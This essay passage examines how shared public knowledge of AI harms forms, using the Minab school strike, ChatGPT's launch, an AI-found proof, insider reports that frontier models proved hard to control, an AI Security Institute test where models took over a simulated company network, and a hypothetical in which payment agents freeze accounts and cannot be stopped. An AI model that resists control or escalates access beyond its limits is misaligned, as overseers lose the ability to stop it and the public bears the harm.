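After some disasters, people disagree about whether AI was involved. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the American military used Maven, an AI-enabled system from the company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

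Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by 26 November.

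People who followed the war could know that the children had died and that others knew it too, but they couldn't count on one another to explain the deaths in the same way. Someone who blames the software may want limits on AI targeting, while someone who blames outdated intelligence wants better records, and someone who blames the people who ignored warnings wants them punished. Suppose 90 percent of legislators want something done and divide evenly among these remedies. Each remedy then has only 30 percent support, so a legislator who needs a majority to join her before she acts won't expect one.

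More than one of these explanations could be true. A system that helps people choose targets faster may also leave them less time to notice that a record is out of date. If an official investigation found this, it could give legislators one account to argue from, as the commission on Three Mile Island did. But the Pentagon would be judging its own operation, and many people might not believe its findings.

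### Trying it for oneself

A demonstration leaves less room for dispute if people can repeat it. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. Altman said a million people had signed up within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated the site had 100 million monthly users by January.

OpenAI had been selling developers access to similar language models for months before it released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was easier to talk to, but the bigger change was that many more people knew what such a model could do. In March 2023, 58 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had heard of ChatGPT, and 14 percent had tried it. By June 2026, 90 percent had heard of it, according to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of adults were using chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily.

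Each ChatGPT user had a different conversation, in private. A teacher who tried it learned that it could write her pupils' essays, but she needed headlines, screenshots and staffroom talk to learn that other teachers knew this too. There was so much of all three that she could soon assume that they knew.

AI companies could also see that their rivals had noticed the same opportunity, which gave them a reason to hurry. Google had built a similar chatbot but had been cautious about releasing it. In February 2023, Google and Microsoft announced chatbots for their search engines within a day of each other, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." A striking demonstration can therefore lead companies to hurry rather than take more care.

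Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. But the first open letters and Altman's Senate testimony came between those surveys, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of the increase.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Few people can try out a mathematical proof, but this one came in a form that a computer can check, so a mathematician can confirm the proof without trusting OpenAI and knows that every other mathematician can do the same.

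According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Unlike the dispute over Minab, this dispute over credit doesn't put the central fact in doubt, because people can see that the proof works without settling who had the idea. Mathematicians can plan around that fact together. For example, a journal that wants authors to disclose their use of AI may worry less about losing them if it expects other journals to ask too. Most voters, however, have to take the mathematicians' word for the result and have no decision to make that depends on it.

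### What insiders know

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

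A worried employee at OpenAI could learn from the article that people at Anthropic were worried too, which she couldn't easily have asked them. But "many" might mean forty people or four hundred, and she still couldn't tell whether the colleague at the next desk was worried. The article wouldn't help her much if she would refuse to work on a model only when most of her team refused too. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, by contrast, could look up each other's names.

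The companies' replies may have been more useful to outsiders. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Both companies made these statements on the record, knowing that each other and regulators would read them.

A week later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a technical finding that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

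The institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, a rating OpenAI had defined in advance. Under OpenAI's framework, according to Platformer, the company will "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is closer than most AI news to the kind of alarm Katja Grace described, which people build after agreeing on what it means. But only OpenAI agreed to this one, and OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Rivals that hear of the rating learn what the models can do, but not how they should respond.

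A security specialist who reads the institute's report can assume that others in her field have read it. Voters are much less likely to have heard of it, given how many never heard about a real break-in. That may not matter if the response is up to specialists, because banks and software companies can agree to strengthen their defences without waiting for public opinion. It matters more if legislators need to believe that voters will back them.

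### What a televised AI accident would need

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and stranded passengers could see each other looking at the same blue error screens. CrowdStrike admitted the cause within hours. Congress held a hearing two months later but passed no law in response.

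The CrowdStrike outage, which did not involve AI, was about as public as an accident can be, and nobody seriously disputed its cause. But there was no demand that people had been waiting to make together. Each business could repair its own computers and decide for itself whether to keep buying from CrowdStrike.

An AI accident with more lasting consequences would probably look more like Three Mile Island. Suppose AI agents running a payment network start freezing accounts one Saturday. Shoppers see the cards of everyone else in the queue fail too. Television crews arrive, and that evening the developer admits it can't stop the agents. The trouble lasts until Monday, so people have time to follow the story and tell each other to watch. Suppose also that Congress already has a bill requiring companies to be able to shut such agents down. A senator who supported the bill but didn't want to be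 alone could now expect others to support it too. Without that bill, senators would have to choose among remedies, as they did at the "Rogue AI" hearing, while the public's attention moved elsewhere.

People can also agree on something false. On the weekend after the Three Mile Island accident began, officials and reporters warned that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor might explode. Engineers soon worked out that it couldn't, because there was too little oxygen, but by then the fear had spread. In the first days after an AI accident, people might likewise agree on a remedy for a problem that investigators later rule out.

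Some harms would never produce such a weekend. If companies hand over decisions to AI a few at a time, no particular day stands out, just as none did when Egypt's loaves shrank. Severe harm can also reach people one at a time. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using software that scored applicants for risk and treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Each family got its own letter and had little way of knowing how many others had received one.

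Journalists and a few politicians gathered the cases. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. So a hidden harm can become common knowledge, but unlike with a televised accident, someone has to gather and publicize the cases first, and the harm continues in the meantime.

### Change without a single event

People may also change their minds gradually, without an accident. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that by September most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Many of them had probably never heard of Hugging Face, so their worry must have come largely from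 other sources, such as their own use of AI or news about jobs and children.

Surveys show mixed trends in public trust in AI. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier but more than in 2023 or 2024. In the Rutgers surveys, overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed, because Democrats lost confidence while Republicans gained it.

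Gradual evidence is enough for decisions that people can make alone, such as whether to let a child use a chatbot. It can sometimes be enough for a coordination problem too. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd in which each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The same reasoning applies to a Senate bill. One senator might be willing to sponsor it alone, another once it has one sponsor, another once it has two, and so on up to a senator who needs ninety-nine. Each signature then brings in the next senator until all hundred have signed.

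Suppose the senator who needed one sponsor before signing now needs two. The first senator signs and nobody follows, although opinion in this Senate is almost exactly what it was in the other. A single briefing that reassured the senator who now needs two would take the bill from one sponsor to a hundred, and observers would find no major event that explained the change.

Real senators' thresholds won't form such a neat sequence, and one more briefing will rarely be enough to pass a bill. But the model shows how evidence can build up for years with no visible effect and then seem to work all at once. It also assumes that senators can see who has signed. If they kept their support private, the bill would stay at one sponsor however much evidence they had read.
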